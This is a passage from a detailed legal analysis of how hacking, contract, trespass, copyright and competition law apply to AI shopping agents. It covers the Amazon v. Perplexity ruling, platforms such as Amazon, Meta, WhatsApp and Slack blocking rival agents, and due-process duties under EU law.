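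The judges then considered whether Perplexity entered Amazon's system indirectly, by using the assistant as its tool. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a protected computer, which the judges took to mean a person, so the assistant couldn't be responsible. They followed *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), in which the Supreme Court defined "access" as entering a computer system or a part of one. They held that the customer enters Amazon's system with the assistant's help, and that Perplexity doesn't enter it by receiving screenshots and sending instructions.

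The second step is less convincing than the first. The legal definition of "whoever" that the judges cited includes companies, so ruling out the assistant still leaves two possible intruders: the customer, who chose the errand, and Perplexity, whose servers determined each click. Contact between servers can't be the whole test either, because a hacker who breaks into a bank's system by controlling a stranger's computer has surely accessed that system, even if the hacker's own machine never contacted it.

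Perplexity differs from that hacker mainly because the customer has an Amazon account and asked for its help. The customer's wishes therefore seem at least as important as the route the messages take. The law firm Ropes & Gray reads the decision as resting on the route.

The judges also had to explain why *Power Ventures* didn't decide the case. They pointed out that most of that opinion was about authorisation and that it largely assumed there had been access. Cooley adds that Power Ventures' own systems caused messages to go out on Facebook without passing through a user's computer.

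A later case, *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022), helped Perplexity more. A district court found that a browser extension wasn't accessing Meta's servers when it passively collected data that Meta had already sent to users. The case didn't fit exactly, because Comet's assistant clicks as well as collecting data.

### Why the judges read the law narrowly

The CFAA uses the same words for crimes and private lawsuits, so if Amazon had won on a broad meaning of "access", prosecutors could have used that meaning too. The judges worried in particular that, under that meaning, customers who used Perplexity's assistant to shop on Amazon would be helping it break into Amazon's computers. They doubted that Congress had meant to make that a crime.

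Under the rule of lenity, courts resolve real ambiguity in a criminal law in favour of the accused. The judges also thought Amazon's reading was far from the law's original purpose of punishing hacking.

These are good reasons for caution, though a narrower rule might have protected customers as well. The court could have limited liability to developers that, like Power Ventures, ignored a direct warning, since few shoppers would receive one.

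Naming the customer as the one who enters Amazon's computers may expose the customer to hacking claims from Amazon, a possibility Goldman raises in comments McCarthy published on the ruling. *Van Buren* suggests that such a claim would usually fail. In that case, a police officer took money to search a licence-plate database, and the Supreme Court held that he hadn't broken the CFAA because he was allowed to use the database, though not for that purpose. A customer with an open Amazon account is also allowed in, even if Amazon forbids the method of access. The result might differ if Amazon had closed the account and the customer kept getting back in.

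California's law gave Amazon a better argument because it covers a person who causes a computer to be accessed, and its definition of access includes causing input to a computer. Perplexity's instructions seem to help cause the input that reaches Amazon. SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) reports that the judges replied that the law still focuses on the person who accesses the computer or causes the access, and that this person was the user. That doesn't fully explain why Perplexity and the user couldn't both have caused the access.

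Amazon's evidence of harm was weak too. The judges considered a worse shopping experience too abstract a harm, and thought customers would blame the assistant, since they had chosen to use it. Amazon also offered only limited evidence of a cybersecurity risk. Its worries about hijacked agents may still be reasonable, but an owner that wants an emergency order needs proof that the danger is likely to affect its own business.

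### What the court left undecided

The judges limited their ruling to "access" under the two hacking laws, on the facts before them. "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," they wrote. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) points out that the judges didn't decide whether Perplexity had authorisation or whether Amazon had lost $5,000. They also left open whether a developer with more control over its agent might be the one accessing a site. The appeal was about a temporary order, so they decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on the evidence so far.

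On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, according to FindLaw (2026). The court refused on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported. Amazon then returned to the district court with an amended complaint. Constantin, reporting on 21 September, described the complaint as relying on contract law instead of hacking law.

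If Amazon's new evidence from Perplexity's servers shows that those servers contacted Amazon's directly, it would undermine the factual basis of the August ruling, and Amazon could reasonably try its hacking claims again.

### How a different design could change the result

Law firms advising developers drew much the same lesson from the case. WSGR tells them to avoid direct connections between their own computers and the websites their agents visit. The likely position of a developer under the CFAA, at least in the courts that follow the Ninth Circuit, depends on where its agent runs:

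| Where the agent runs | Whose computer contacts the site | Developer's likely position |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely on the user's device | The user's | Safest, because the developer takes no part in the visit |
| In the user's browser, with instructions from the developer's servers | The user's | Probably doesn't "access" the site |
| In the user's browser, but choosing its own errands | The user's | Undecided |
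| On the developer's servers, signed in to the user's account | The developer's | At risk, especially after a warning |
| On the developer's servers, reading only public pages | The developer's | Accesses the site, but probably needs no permission |

The last row follows from *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022). hiQ collected information from public LinkedIn profiles, and the Ninth Circuit held that this probably wasn't access "without authorization", because the pages were open to anyone.

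A shopper might not notice whether an agent works in their own browser or signs in from the developer's servers. Both kinds could buy the same water filter from the same account, and a developer might prefer its own servers so that the agent can keep working after the shopper closes the laptop. The difference is also a poor measure of risk. Comet still sends pictures of the customer's screen to Perplexity, so its design doesn't confine account details to the customer's computer.

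The legal test is therefore a poor guide for owners deciding which agents deserve restriction. But it gives developers a fairly clear rule to follow, at least until agents start choosing for themselves what to buy.

### Contract

The August ruling left owners free to regulate access through their terms of service. In *hiQ*, LinkedIn lost its hacking argument in the Ninth Circuit, but the district court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping the site and using fake profiles. Ropes & Gray report that the case ended when both sides agreed to a judgment for $500,000 and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

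An owner first has to show that somebody agreed to its rules. Amazon can easily show this for customers who signed up for an account, but it is harder for casual visitors. In *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), the Ninth Circuit refused to enforce terms that the retailer had only linked to at the bottom of its pages, because a customer might never have noticed them.

A site's terms may not restrict what account holders do while logged out. In *Meta v. Bright Data* (2024), a California district court held that Facebook's and Instagram's terms didn't prohibit Bright Data from collecting public data while logged out, even though the company had accounts. A contract that clearly covers an agent at checkout may therefore not cover the same agent when it compares prices on public pages.

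Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which allows software to form a contract even if no person reviewed what it did. A user whose agent opens an account and clicks "I agree" could well be bound by terms the user never saw. This helps owners, but it makes the user's consent even weaker than when people click without reading.

The developer usually hasn't agreed to anything by supplying an agent. Perplexity is unusual because it ran its own Amazon accounts in 2024 and presumably had to accept Amazon's conditions to open them. Amazon could argue that those conditions still bind Perplexity. Perplexity could reply that Comet works through customers' accounts, not its own.

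Proving a loss is the other difficulty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each agent visit costs a shop 30 cents in advertising and one cent in server load. A customer whose agent visits 20 times a year costs the shop $6.20, which isn't worth a lawsuit. If 100,000 customers do the same, the shop loses $620,000, but it would have to sue its own customers to recover it. A judge might also subtract the shop's profit on anything the agents bought.

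An owner would rather sue the developer for *tortious interference*, which means knowingly causing other people to break their contracts. Kaba's letter would help Amazon show that Perplexity knew about Amazon's conditions. But Amazon would still have to prove that customers broke binding terms and that these breaches harmed Amazon. Perplexity could answer that customers chose for themselves to use Comet.

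Goldman compares the issue to Ticketmaster's 2007 case against RMG, which, as Goldman understands the facts, kept helping ticket brokers use its software. If only the person who gives the command is responsible, Ticketmaster should perhaps have sued the brokers instead. Goldman thinks courts may examine closely how much help each developer gives, which would produce inconsistent results and expensive cases.

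Copyright law can also limit what an owner can enforce by contract. When the social network X tried to stop Bright Data from scraping public posts, a California judge dismissed its claims in 2024, partly because X was using its terms to control copying that federal copyright law leaves others to control. An owner has a better chance of enforcing its terms against an agent's actions, such as placing orders, than against the copying of public information alone.

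### Trespass to chattels

*Trespass to chattels* is an old legal claim for interfering with somebody's movable property, and owners have applied it to computer servers. It doesn't require a contract, so an owner can bring it against a developer that never agreed to the owner's terms.

In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), eBay sued a company that gathered listings from several auction sites so people could search them all at once. Bidder's Edge was sending eBay about 100,000 requests a day, which eBay put at no more than 1.53% of its traffic, hardly enough to slow the site. The judge still ordered Bidder's Edge to stop its automated searches, largely because other companies might copy it and together overload eBay's servers.

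The California Supreme Court made such claims harder to win in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003). A former Intel employee had sent six critical emails to as many as 35,000 of the company's staff. Intel complained that the emails distracted its staff, but the emails hadn't damaged its computers or stopped them working properly. The court held that Intel had to show such damage or impairment, not just annoyance at the message.

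Amazon's complaint about a worse shopping experience resembles Intel's complaint about distraction, because neither describes a problem with a server. An argument about traffic would be stronger. Platforms told Pattison and colleagues that an agent generates 20 times as much traffic as a person. At that rate, if one visitor in 100 uses an agent, a site's traffic rises by 19%, and the owner might be able to show that it had to buy more capacity. If only one visitor in 10,000 uses one, traffic rises by about 0.19%, which few owners would notice.

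The 2000 decision let eBay count the traffic that future imitators might add. After *Hamidi*, an owner would be unwise to rely on that. The owner also has to decide whose traffic to count. If a court treats every user of a browser agent as a separate visitor, each user adds very little traffic, and the owner would again need to persuade the court that the developer is responsible for the total. The Ninth Circuit expressly left that kind of question open.

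### Copyright and anti-circumvention law

Copyright protects articles, photographs and reviews, but not facts such as a price or a delivery date, so it helps a newspaper more than a shop. A newspaper would still have to overcome a defence of *fair use*, the rule that allows some copying without permission, and show who made the copy. Goldman mentions a case in which the cable company Cablevision let customers record programmes on its equipment. The court held that the customers made the copies because they pressed the button. Perplexity could similarly argue that a user who asks Comet to summarise an article is the one making the copy.

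Owners may have a stronger claim under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids people to bypass technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, or to supply tools designed mainly for that purpose. WSGR lists claims under the Act among those that the Amazon ruling left open.

The argument about agents resembles an older case about a game bot. Glider was a program that played the online game *World of Warcraft* for its user, and the game's owner, Blizzard, banned such bots in its terms. In *MDY Industries v. Blizzard Entertainment* (2010), the Ninth Circuit held that players who used Glider broke their contract but didn't infringe Blizzard's copyright, because a ban on bots has nothing to do with copying. Glider's developer therefore wasn't liable for helping anyone infringe, but it had broken the anti-circumvention law by selling a tool that got past Blizzard's bot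 detector, which controlled access to the live game. The court sent Blizzard's claim for interference with its contracts back for trial.

Amazon says something similar happened in August 2025, when it put up a barrier and a developer released an update that got past it. The developer in *MDY* was liable even though players had chosen to run the program on their own computers. Rijo's conclusion that no statute lets retailers and publishers bar agent traffic is therefore too strong.

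Amazon would still have difficulties that Blizzard didn't. A live game is plainly a copyrighted work, but a customer's order history and a checkout page are mostly facts. Customers are also entitled to see those pages, so Perplexity could argue that a barrier against agents controls how people shop rather than who may see a copyrighted work. A paywalled newspaper would probably have a stronger case if the agent bypassed the paywall. If a subscriber signed in and let the agent read, the newspaper might have only a contract claim.

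### Courts elsewhere

The Ninth Circuit was the first federal appeals court to decide how the CFAA applies to AI agents, according to WSGR. Its rulings bind federal courts in nine western states, including California and Washington, where many technology companies are based. Courts elsewhere can disagree.

Britain's law is also worded differently. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 covers a person who makes a computer perform any function intending to obtain or enable access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. It doesn't require the person's own computer to contact the target. Perplexity's argument about the route of the messages would probably be weaker there, and the case would depend more on whether a customer can authorise an agent that Amazon has refused.

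European owners can also use contracts. *Ryanair v PR Aviation* (2015) concerned a price-comparison site that took flight data from the airline's website. The EU's highest court held that an owner may restrict the use of a database by contract even if neither copyright nor the EU's special database right protects that database. Whether a visitor has agreed to the contract depends on national law.

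### Blocking without a suit

An owner can often block an agent without suing. The August ruling lifted an order against Perplexity, but it didn't require Amazon to allow Comet on its site. Amazon can still try to detect and block Comet, as it did in September with Meta's assistant Muse. Americans have no general legal right to use an agent on somebody else's website. Senator Warner's bill would create one for large platforms, but it hasn't become law.

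Owners who want to block agents now face a legal limit as well as the practical difficulty of detecting them. Under the August ruling, a block and a warning letter don't together make further visits unlawful for a developer whose agent works through its users' browsers, as owners had reason to think after *Power Ventures*. An owner whose block fails may have to improve it instead of asking a court to enforce it.

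### What eBay could do about a buy-for-me agent

eBay can enforce its ban on buy-for-me agents without a court order. It can block an agent, slow it down, or suspend the accounts of customers who use it. It must still follow its own user agreement and laws that protect customers, such as disability law, and a big marketplace may also have to consider competition law.

eBay's chances of getting a court order would depend heavily on how the agent works. If the agent signs in from the developer's own servers, eBay should first tell the developer in writing to stop. If the visits continue, *Power Ventures* gives it a reasonable claim under the CFAA. The written refusal also matters for a claim of interference with contracts, because it proves that the developer knew about the ban.

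If the agent works in customers' browsers, as Comet does, eBay would do better to start with that interference claim. It could add an anti-circumvention claim if the developer had deliberately bypassed a barrier protecting copyrighted material. Trespass would be worth adding only if eBay's engineers could show that the agent had slowed eBay's servers or forced the company to buy new ones. Suing customers would be legally simpler than any of these claims, but it would bring in little money and probably a lot of bad publicity.

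eBay should also collect evidence before it files anything. Records of mistaken orders, refunds and hijacked accounts would be much more persuasive than Amazon's general worries about the shopping experience. An order to stop is probably a more realistic goal than a large payment, since the loss from each purchase is small.

A judge would ask eBay to prove that an agent was doing harm, but eBay can block the agent without proof. Most owners will probably block agents rather than sue, so courts will hear about only a small share of the agents that owners turn away.

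## When owners shut out rival agents

An owner that blocks an agent usually says it is protecting its customers or its systems, but the same rule may also protect its income.

### What an owner gains from a block

One commercial motive is to protect advertising income, which for Amazon was about $56 billion in 2024. An owner with its own agent also wants customers to use it, since the owner decides what that agent recommends. Owners want customer data too. A shop learns a lot from what people look at and don't buy, but when an outside agent does the comparing, the agent's developer may learn more than the shop does. An owner that controls the only way in can also charge for access, even if admitting an agent costs almost nothing.

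An invented example shows how advertising can affect the decision. Suppose a shop earns $2 on each sale, plus $1.50 from adverts when a person does the shopping. An agent's order earns no advertising money, and fraud and mistakes cost an average of 10 cents, so the order is worth $1.90. If the shop blocks the agent, a share *h* of its users will place the order by hand, and the rest will buy elsewhere. The block is profitable when

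*h* × $3.50 > $1.90

which means when *h* is above about 54%. Without adverts, an order placed by hand would be worth only $2, and *h* would have to be above 95%. The agent does the same harm in both cases.

The biggest owners tend to have the most to gain from blocking rival agents, because a marketplace can often count on the agents' users to come back if they already have accounts and subscriptions there. A small shop can't count on most of them returning.

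### How to tell a safety rule from an exclusionary one

*When the Gatekeeper Picks the Agent, Competition Breaks Before It Begins*, an analysis by the law firm FBT Gibbons, suggests asking whether the owner applies the same rule to its own agent and to unaffiliated ones. The firm calls it discrimination "with a fraud-control label" when a shop admits its own agent without registration but makes unaffiliated agents pass harder checks.

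Symmetry is a good place to start, but an owner's own agent may really be safer for the owner, which can inspect its code and switch it off. It is fairer to ask whether an outside agent that met the same standard would get in. Other evidence helps too:

| Evidence | Suggests safety | Suggests exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| The owner's own agent | Meets the same standard | Does what the rule forbids others to do |
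| The risk | Incidents or tests involving this agent or task | A general worry, or a loss of sales |
| Scope | Covers risky tasks, such as payment | Covers harmless tasks as well |
| A way back in | The developer knows what to fix | No change to the agent would be enough |
| Timing | Follows an incident | Coincides with the launch of a competing product |
| Fees | Reflect the cost of serving the agent | Are too high for any rival to pay |

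Timing is the weakest of these, because a new agent can bring new risks on the day it launches. Whether the owner offers a way back in is probably the most telling, because an owner worried about a particular risk has little reason to keep an agent out once the developer has removed that risk.

FBT Gibbons also warns that an owner can spread discrimination across several technical requirements, each of which looks reasonable alone. If four in five outside developers pass each of five checks, and the results are independent, only about a third pass all five (0.8^5 ≈ 33%). A regulator should therefore look at the requirements together.

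### Amazon and Muse

Amazon began blocking Meta's assistant Muse from its store on 20 September 2026. Bishop (2026) reported in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* that Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency, and had already asked Meta to remove the store from Muse entirely. Meta declined, according to Constantin.

Amazon complained that Meta hadn't told it Muse would visit, that Muse doesn't identify itself, and that Muse seems to store customers' log-in details and scrape their account data. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent can use a password without seeing it. Amazon also objected that agents bypass its personalised shopping pages, so customers see products that don't reflect their history. If Amazon is right that Muse stores log-in details, that is a serious risk, but the objection about personalisation has at least as much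 to do with Amazon's sales as with customers' interests.

Amazon has its own shopping agents. Its assistant Rufus helps customers choose products, and its Buy for Me feature, which it began testing in April 2025, places orders on other companies' websites. Amazon's spokesperson said of Muse that such services should "respect service provider decisions about whether or not to participate". But in January 2026 small retailers complained that Amazon had listed their products in its programme without asking them. Amazon replied that they could opt out. An opt-out respects a shop's decision only once the shop has discovered that it is taking part, and Amazon's complaint about Meta was partly that Meta gave no notice.

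Amazon compares Muse to a food delivery app, which needs a restaurant's cooperation. A restaurant may reasonably refuse an app that takes orders in the restaurant's name and leaves the restaurant to handle the complaints. The comparison is weaker for an agent that orders through the customer's own Amazon account, because Amazon already has a direct relationship with that customer.

Because Meta could fix the problems with identification and passwords, they justify keeping Muse out until it does, but not asking Meta to remove the store permanently. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too. That could be a consistent security policy or a policy against rivals. Amazon could settle the question by publishing its conditions for letting these agents in.

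### Meta and WhatsApp

Meta has made much the same argument as Amazon in a venue it owns. Businesses connect to the messaging app WhatsApp through an API, and AI companies once used the API to offer their assistants. People could message ChatGPT, or a smaller assistant such as Luzia, as they would message a travel agent. On 15 October 2025 Meta changed its terms to ban companies from offering AI through the API if AI was their main service there. The new terms, which the Italian competition authority AGCM quotes, let Meta decide what counts as the main service "in its sole discretion".

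WhatsApp said it banned chatbots because they had strained systems that weren't built for them. Companies could still use AI for customer support, according to Pinsent Masons' *Messaging platform faces EU antitrust scrutiny over AI restrictions* (2025).

Server strain is a good reason to limit the number of messages, but Meta's rule didn't depend on how many an agent sent. A general-purpose assistant that sent a thousand messages had to leave, even though an airline's support bot could send a million and stay. Meta's own assistant, Meta AI, also stayed. Meta's *New pricing policy for AI Providers leveraging the WhatsApp Business Platform* (2026) says Meta admits general-purpose assistants only where the law requires it to, and lists Brazil, Türkiye and most of Europe. WhatsApp's systems can evidently cope with them there, which further weakens the argument about server strain.

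The Italian Competition Authority acted first. In July 2025 it opened a case questioning the prominent place that WhatsApp gave to Meta AI, according to its *A576* (2025). In December it ordered Meta to suspend the new terms. It closed the case in June 2026 without deciding whether Meta had broken the law, because the European Commission had extended its own investigation to Italy, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Meta*.

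On 4 March 2026 Meta let AI assistants back onto WhatsApp for a fee. The Commission thought the fee was in practice equivalent to the ban, and on 9 June it ordered Meta to restore free access on the terms that applied before October (European Commission, *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). The order lasts until the Commission decides the case, or until June 2029 at the latest. Ribera, the EU's competition chief, said Meta had given "no convincing justification" for its changes (*Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*, 2026). In the full decision, the Commission also rejected the argument about technical strain, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

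The Commission used this power partly because ordinary cases take so long. Tech Policy Press' *WhatsApp as a Stress Test for Interim Measures* cites a study that found investigations take almost four years on average, by which time a small AI company might have closed. But the findings are provisional, since the Commission only had to show an apparent breach and an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm. Meta appealed in August, according to its lawyers, Slaughter and May. Steptoe's *Must Meta Open WhatsApp to Competing AI Assistants* notes that in 2001 a court suspended similar measures against IMS Health within a few months.

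Meta's strongest objection was that the Commission was letting "OpenAI and some of the largest companies in the world" use a paid product for free (Kelvin Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). The objection looked weak in the spring, when Meta was charging AI companies for a type of message that other businesses could send free. It looks stronger now, because since 1 October 2026 Meta has charged other businesses for those messages too, while AI companies still pay nothing for them in the EU. The fairest solution may be to charge AI companies the same rate as other businesses.

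### Doubao and Slack

Chinese apps have also restricted a rival's agent. In December 2025 ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, released a preview of a phone assistant called Doubao that could read the screen and tap buttons in other companies' apps. Within days, users reported that WeChat was logging them out. The payment app Alipay and the shopping app Taobao restricted the assistant too. Tencent, which owns WeChat, said its existing security controls might have caused the log-outs. ByteDance then switched off the assistant's control of WeChat and limited its use in financial apps.

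The security concern is plausible, because software that can tap any button can also send money. But Tencent and Alibaba have their own assistants, and in January 2026 Alibaba connected its assistant, Qwen, to Alipay and to Taobao, which it owns. If the restrictions are for security, ByteDance should be able to get a similar connection by meeting the same standard.

Salesforce's limits on Slack concern data more than purchases. In May 2025 it changed Slack's terms to bar outside companies from copying messages in bulk or keeping them in a permanent searchable index. Salesforce said it was protecting customers' data. The risk is real, since an outside index can keep a message after its author deletes it, or show it to an employee who has lost permission to read it.

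Salesforce also sells its own AI search, which competes with tools such as Glean. Boulos adds that the company was negotiating preferential rights to data on other platforms while it restricted access to Slack's. A narrower rule could let outside companies keep an index if they promptly applied every deletion and permission change. The employer's wishes should count for a lot, because it owns the messages and chose the outside tool.

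Salesforce also limited new commercial apps from outside its app marketplace to requesting 15 messages a minute from a conversation's history, or 21,600 a day. At that rate, reading ten million messages would take about 463 days. The limit is close to a ban on search tools, though it may be fine for a tool that follows one conversation.

### Ticketmaster and its resellers

An owner can also profit from enforcing its rules too weakly. In September 2025 the FTC and seven states sued Ticketmaster and its parent company, Live Nation. They alleged that Ticketmaster told the public it limited how many tickets each customer could buy but knowingly let professional resellers exceed the limits. According to the complaint, five resellers controlled 6,345 accounts and held 246,407 tickets. Live Nation disputes the claims.

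Ticketmaster's fees explain why it might tolerate this. It charges a fee on the original sale, and if the ticket is resold on its site, it can charge both the reseller and the new buyer. Suppose, with invented rates, that it earns $15 on a $100 ticket. If a reseller then sells it for $200, and Ticketmaster takes 10% from the reseller and 15% from the buyer, it earns another $50. According to the complaint, Ticketmaster collected $3.7 billion in resale fees between 2019 and 2024.

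If the allegations are right, Ticketmaster had a sensible rule and could have enforced it better, but earned more when resellers broke it. A law that only stopped owners from excluding agents would not address this lax enforcement. A regulator would also need to check whether an owner enforces its advertised limits, especially against accounts that bring in large fees.

### Refusing to deal with a rival

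American competition law seldom forces a company to deal with its rivals. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), a customer of another phone company complained that Verizon gave competitors poor access to its network. The Supreme Court rejected the claim, reasoning that forced sharing can discourage companies from building valuable systems and that courts are poorly suited to setting prices and terms. The Court also considered that regulators already supervised access to Verizon's network, which they don't do for Amazon's store.

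The main exception comes from *Aspen Skiing* (1985). A company that ran three of the four ski areas in Aspen had for years sold a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth. It ended the arrangement and then refused to sell lift tickets to its rival, even at the full retail price. The evidence suggested it was giving up profitable sales to weaken its rival. In *Trinko*, the Court described *Aspen Skiing* as at or near the outer limit of liability.

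Muse resembles the fourth ski area in one respect, because its users would pay Amazon's full price. But Amazon never agreed to work with Muse, so Meta can't point to a profitable arrangement that Amazon ended. AI companies that had used WhatsApp or Slack would come closer to fitting the exception, because Meta and Salesforce once gave them access. They would still have to prove that the owner had monopoly power and had used it to harm competition.

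*Trinko* concerns a company acting alone. If several marketplaces agreed to block the same agent, they would face the stricter rules against agreements between competitors. But similar policies alone wouldn't prove an agreement, since each marketplace may have decided separately that agents threaten its advertising.

European law is more open to these claims. Steptoe explains that a first refusal of access is generally unlawful only if rivals can't do without the access, while withdrawing access that a company once gave is easier to challenge. This protects businesses that relied on an open system, but it could also make owners reluctant to open one, because admitting agents for a year as an experiment carries more legal risk than never admitting them. Regulators could reduce that reluctance by treating a trial more leniently if the owner announced its length and conditions beforehand.

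### The Digital Markets Act

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) sets duties in advance for the largest platforms, which it calls gatekeepers, so the Commission doesn't have to prove in each case that a gatekeeper dominates a market. But a company is a gatekeeper only for particular services, so the same owner can have duties in one venue and not in another. The General Court of the European Union (2026) annulled Meta's designation for its Marketplace service and upheld the one for its Messenger app.

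The DMA has done little for AI agents so far. Steptoe points out that the Commission used ordinary competition law against Meta because none of the DMA's duties properly fitted the WhatsApp case. The duty to open a messaging service applies to competing messaging services, not to AI assistants that need the API. In April 2026 the Commission finished its first review of the DMA and decided not to designate AI services as a new category, according to FBT Gibbons.

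Another of the Act's duties may be more useful. Gatekeepers must let users transfer their data, continuously and free of charge, to companies the users authorise. An agent might use this to read someone's order history, but not to place an order.

Boulos objects that competition law only deals with abuses by monopolies, while refusing agents is common across the industry. If 50 medium-sized shops each block an agent, perhaps none of them has enough market power to break the law. Competition will solve part of that problem if one shop admits the agent and wins customers by doing so, but it won't help much if every shop earns more from adverts than it could gain from agents' orders. A general right of access would apply to those shops, but it would also bind small owners who have good reasons to refuse.

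### Access to bank accounts

Banking law already requires some owners to admit outside services. Under EU payment rules that have applied since 2018, a licensed company can read a customer's account or start a payment with the customer's consent, even without a contract with the bank. The bank may refuse only for objective, documented reasons related to unauthorised or fraudulent access. It generally has to tell the customer why, and it must report the refusal to its regulator.

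In October 2024 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau adopted a narrower rule, which required banks to share a customer's data, free of charge, with companies the customer had authorised. A bank could refuse because of a specific security risk if it applied its standard consistently and without discrimination. Banks challenged the rule, and in October 2025 a federal court in Kentucky barred the bureau from enforcing it while the bureau reconsidered it.

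Both sets of rules let banks keep out dangerous services without letting them refuse every competitor. They are a better model for agents that handle money than for agents that only compare prices, because licensing is expensive. A bank also has to know which company is asking for access, and many websites still can't tell.

### An owner with two duties

Only a law that requires access overrides an owner's terms, and even then the owner can usually keep its safety rules. The Commission, for example, told Meta to restore its earlier terms for AI assistants but didn't tell it to drop every condition.

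A true conflict is less common. It arises when one law requires an owner to admit an agent, another requires the owner to keep its customers' accounts safe, and the owner can't do both. Suppose a bank learns that the developer of a budgeting agent has accidentally published the access keys for 5,000 accounts. Leaving the keys active would expose the customers to theft, but blocking every budgeting agent would go far beyond the danger. The bank should:

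1. Cancel the 5,000 keys immediately and keep its evidence.
2. Tell the affected customers and the developer what has happened, and what the developer has to fix.
3. Report the suspension to the regulator and ask for guidance if the two duties still conflict.
4. Check whether its own agent has the same weakness, and suspend it too if it does.
5. Issue new keys once the developer has fixed the problem.

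The law should protect a bank that suspends an agent's access in good faith, even if the danger turns out to be smaller than it seemed. Otherwise the bank might hesitate while thieves empty the accounts. But if the bank still refuses to issue new keys a month after the developer has fixed the problem, the regulator should require it to name a remaining risk or restore access.

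## Whether owners' decisions can be seen and contested

A European bank that refuses access to a budgeting agent generally has to tell the customer why. Most other owners can block an agent without telling anyone. Suppose a shop sends an agent an empty page. The agent reports that it found no water filter under $30, and its user assumes that the shop has none or that the agent works badly. The user won't complain to the shop, because nothing suggests that the shop blocked the agent.

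### What private rule-makers owe the people they govern

Owners' decisions were hard to see on social networks before AI agents arrived. In July 2016, a live video of the aftermath of the police shooting of Philando Castile disappeared from Facebook, then returned a few hours later with a warning label. Facebook blamed a "technical glitch" and gave no details, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the removal was a fault or a decision.

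*The New Governors* (Klonick, 2018) begins with that incident, then examines how Facebook, YouTube and Twitter moderated posts. Interviews and internal documents showed that the companies had built something like a legal system, with detailed rules and staff trained to apply them. But Klonick found users "essentially powerless" within it and criticised the lack of an appeals system for individuals. Among other things, Klonick suggests that platforms voluntarily adopt "technological due process", the legal scholar Danielle Citron's term for notice, a hearing and openness about how decision-makers write and apply their rules. Klonick admits that platforms have little reason to do so unless they fear stricter regulation.

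*Federal Rules of Platform Procedure* (Van Loo, 2020) proposes requiring large platforms to decide disputes within a time limit, let people inspect the case against them and provide a human decision-maker in important cases. Permanent bans would be harder to impose, and people could appeal to a body outside the company. People who aren't customers could also bring complaints. That would matter to developers, who may have no account with the owner that blocks their agents.

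Van Loo borrows the US Supreme Court's test for government decisions to decide how much procedure is worthwhile. The test weighs what the person stands to lose, how far an extra safeguard would reduce mistakes, and what the safeguard would cost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a human review costs $5 and prevents a wrongful decision in one case out of ten. If the decision would close an account worth $200 to its user, the review prevents an average loss of $20. If it would only stop an agent from loading a page worth 50 cents to the user, the review prevents an average loss of five cents, and an automatic message naming the rule makes more sense. Van Loo cautions that no agreed formula can settle this, because fairness counts as well as money.

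A coalition of organisations, advocates and academics drew up the more modest Santa Clara Principles in 2018. According to Benton Institute's *The Santa Clara Principles on Transparency and Accountability in Content Moderation*, the principles are that companies should publish how many posts they remove and accounts they suspend, tell each affected user why, and offer an appeal. Owners could easily adapt the first principle to agents by publishing how many they refuse and why. Separate figures for owners' own agents and their rivals' agents would help regulators spot favouritism.

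Small owners shouldn't have to offer court-like procedures. *Even Under Kind Masters* (2021), a paper from the US advocacy group Public Knowledge, would require due process of dominant platforms, identified by the criteria telecoms regulators use for dominance and by the harm a platform can do to a user. Large owners may benefit from better procedures. Van Loo cites an eBay analysis that found buyers and sellers mostly kept using the site after a dispute if eBay had resolved it quickly, whether or not they had won.

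### Who should hear about a refusal

The owner can send the agent an immediate, machine-readable refusal. A clear refusal may reduce the owner's traffic, since some of the programs that Chen and colleagues tested stopped sending requests once a server had refused them. But an agent can't appeal, and it might not pass the refusal on to its user. Its developer has a motive to disguise refusals, because users may abandon a product that many shops reject. If the agent has signed in to the user's account, the owner should therefore leave a message there too.

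The developer needs to know about an owner's decision because it can change the agent, and it may have the most to lose. *Consumer Agents* describes Block Party, an app that let Twitter users block everyone who had liked or reposted an abusive tweet. Twitter ended the app's free access, and Block Party stopped operating. A right of appeal for individual Twitter users wouldn't have helped much, since Twitter's decision was about the app.

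It seems sensible for users to contest decisions about their own accounts and for developers to contest decisions about their products. But if an agent neither signs its requests nor logs in, the owner can't identify the user or developer and can notify only the agent.

A notice is also easier to understand if the owner has already published the rule. *ScrapeBench* showed that websites often state their bans only in their terms of service. It did not show whether websites notify anyone when they enforce those bans.

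### The rights that EU law gives

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022 turned much of this into law. Article 14 requires online intermediaries to explain in their terms how they restrict the information users provide, including any use of automated decisions, and to apply those restrictions objectively and proportionately. Article 17 requires services that store information for their users to give reasons when they restrict someone. The reasons must include the facts, the rule, any use of automation and the ways to challenge the decision.

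Article 20 lets the user complain to the platform for free, and the platform may not decide the complaint by automation alone. Article 21 lets the user take the dispute to a certified outside body. The platform must engage with that body in good faith but isn't bound by its decisions. Both articles exempt most small companies.

These rights fit a deleted post much better than a blocked agent. Article 17, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, also requires owners to give reasons when they close an account or withdraw a service "in whole or in part", but only if they object that information from the user is illegal or breaks their terms. A ban on agents usually concerns how someone uses a site, regardless of the information they provide. The definitions in the text from the Council of the EU (2022) also limit the "recipient" of a service to a natural or legal person, so an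 agent has no right to reasons, though its user may.

| What the owner does | Does Article 17 require reasons? |
|---|---|
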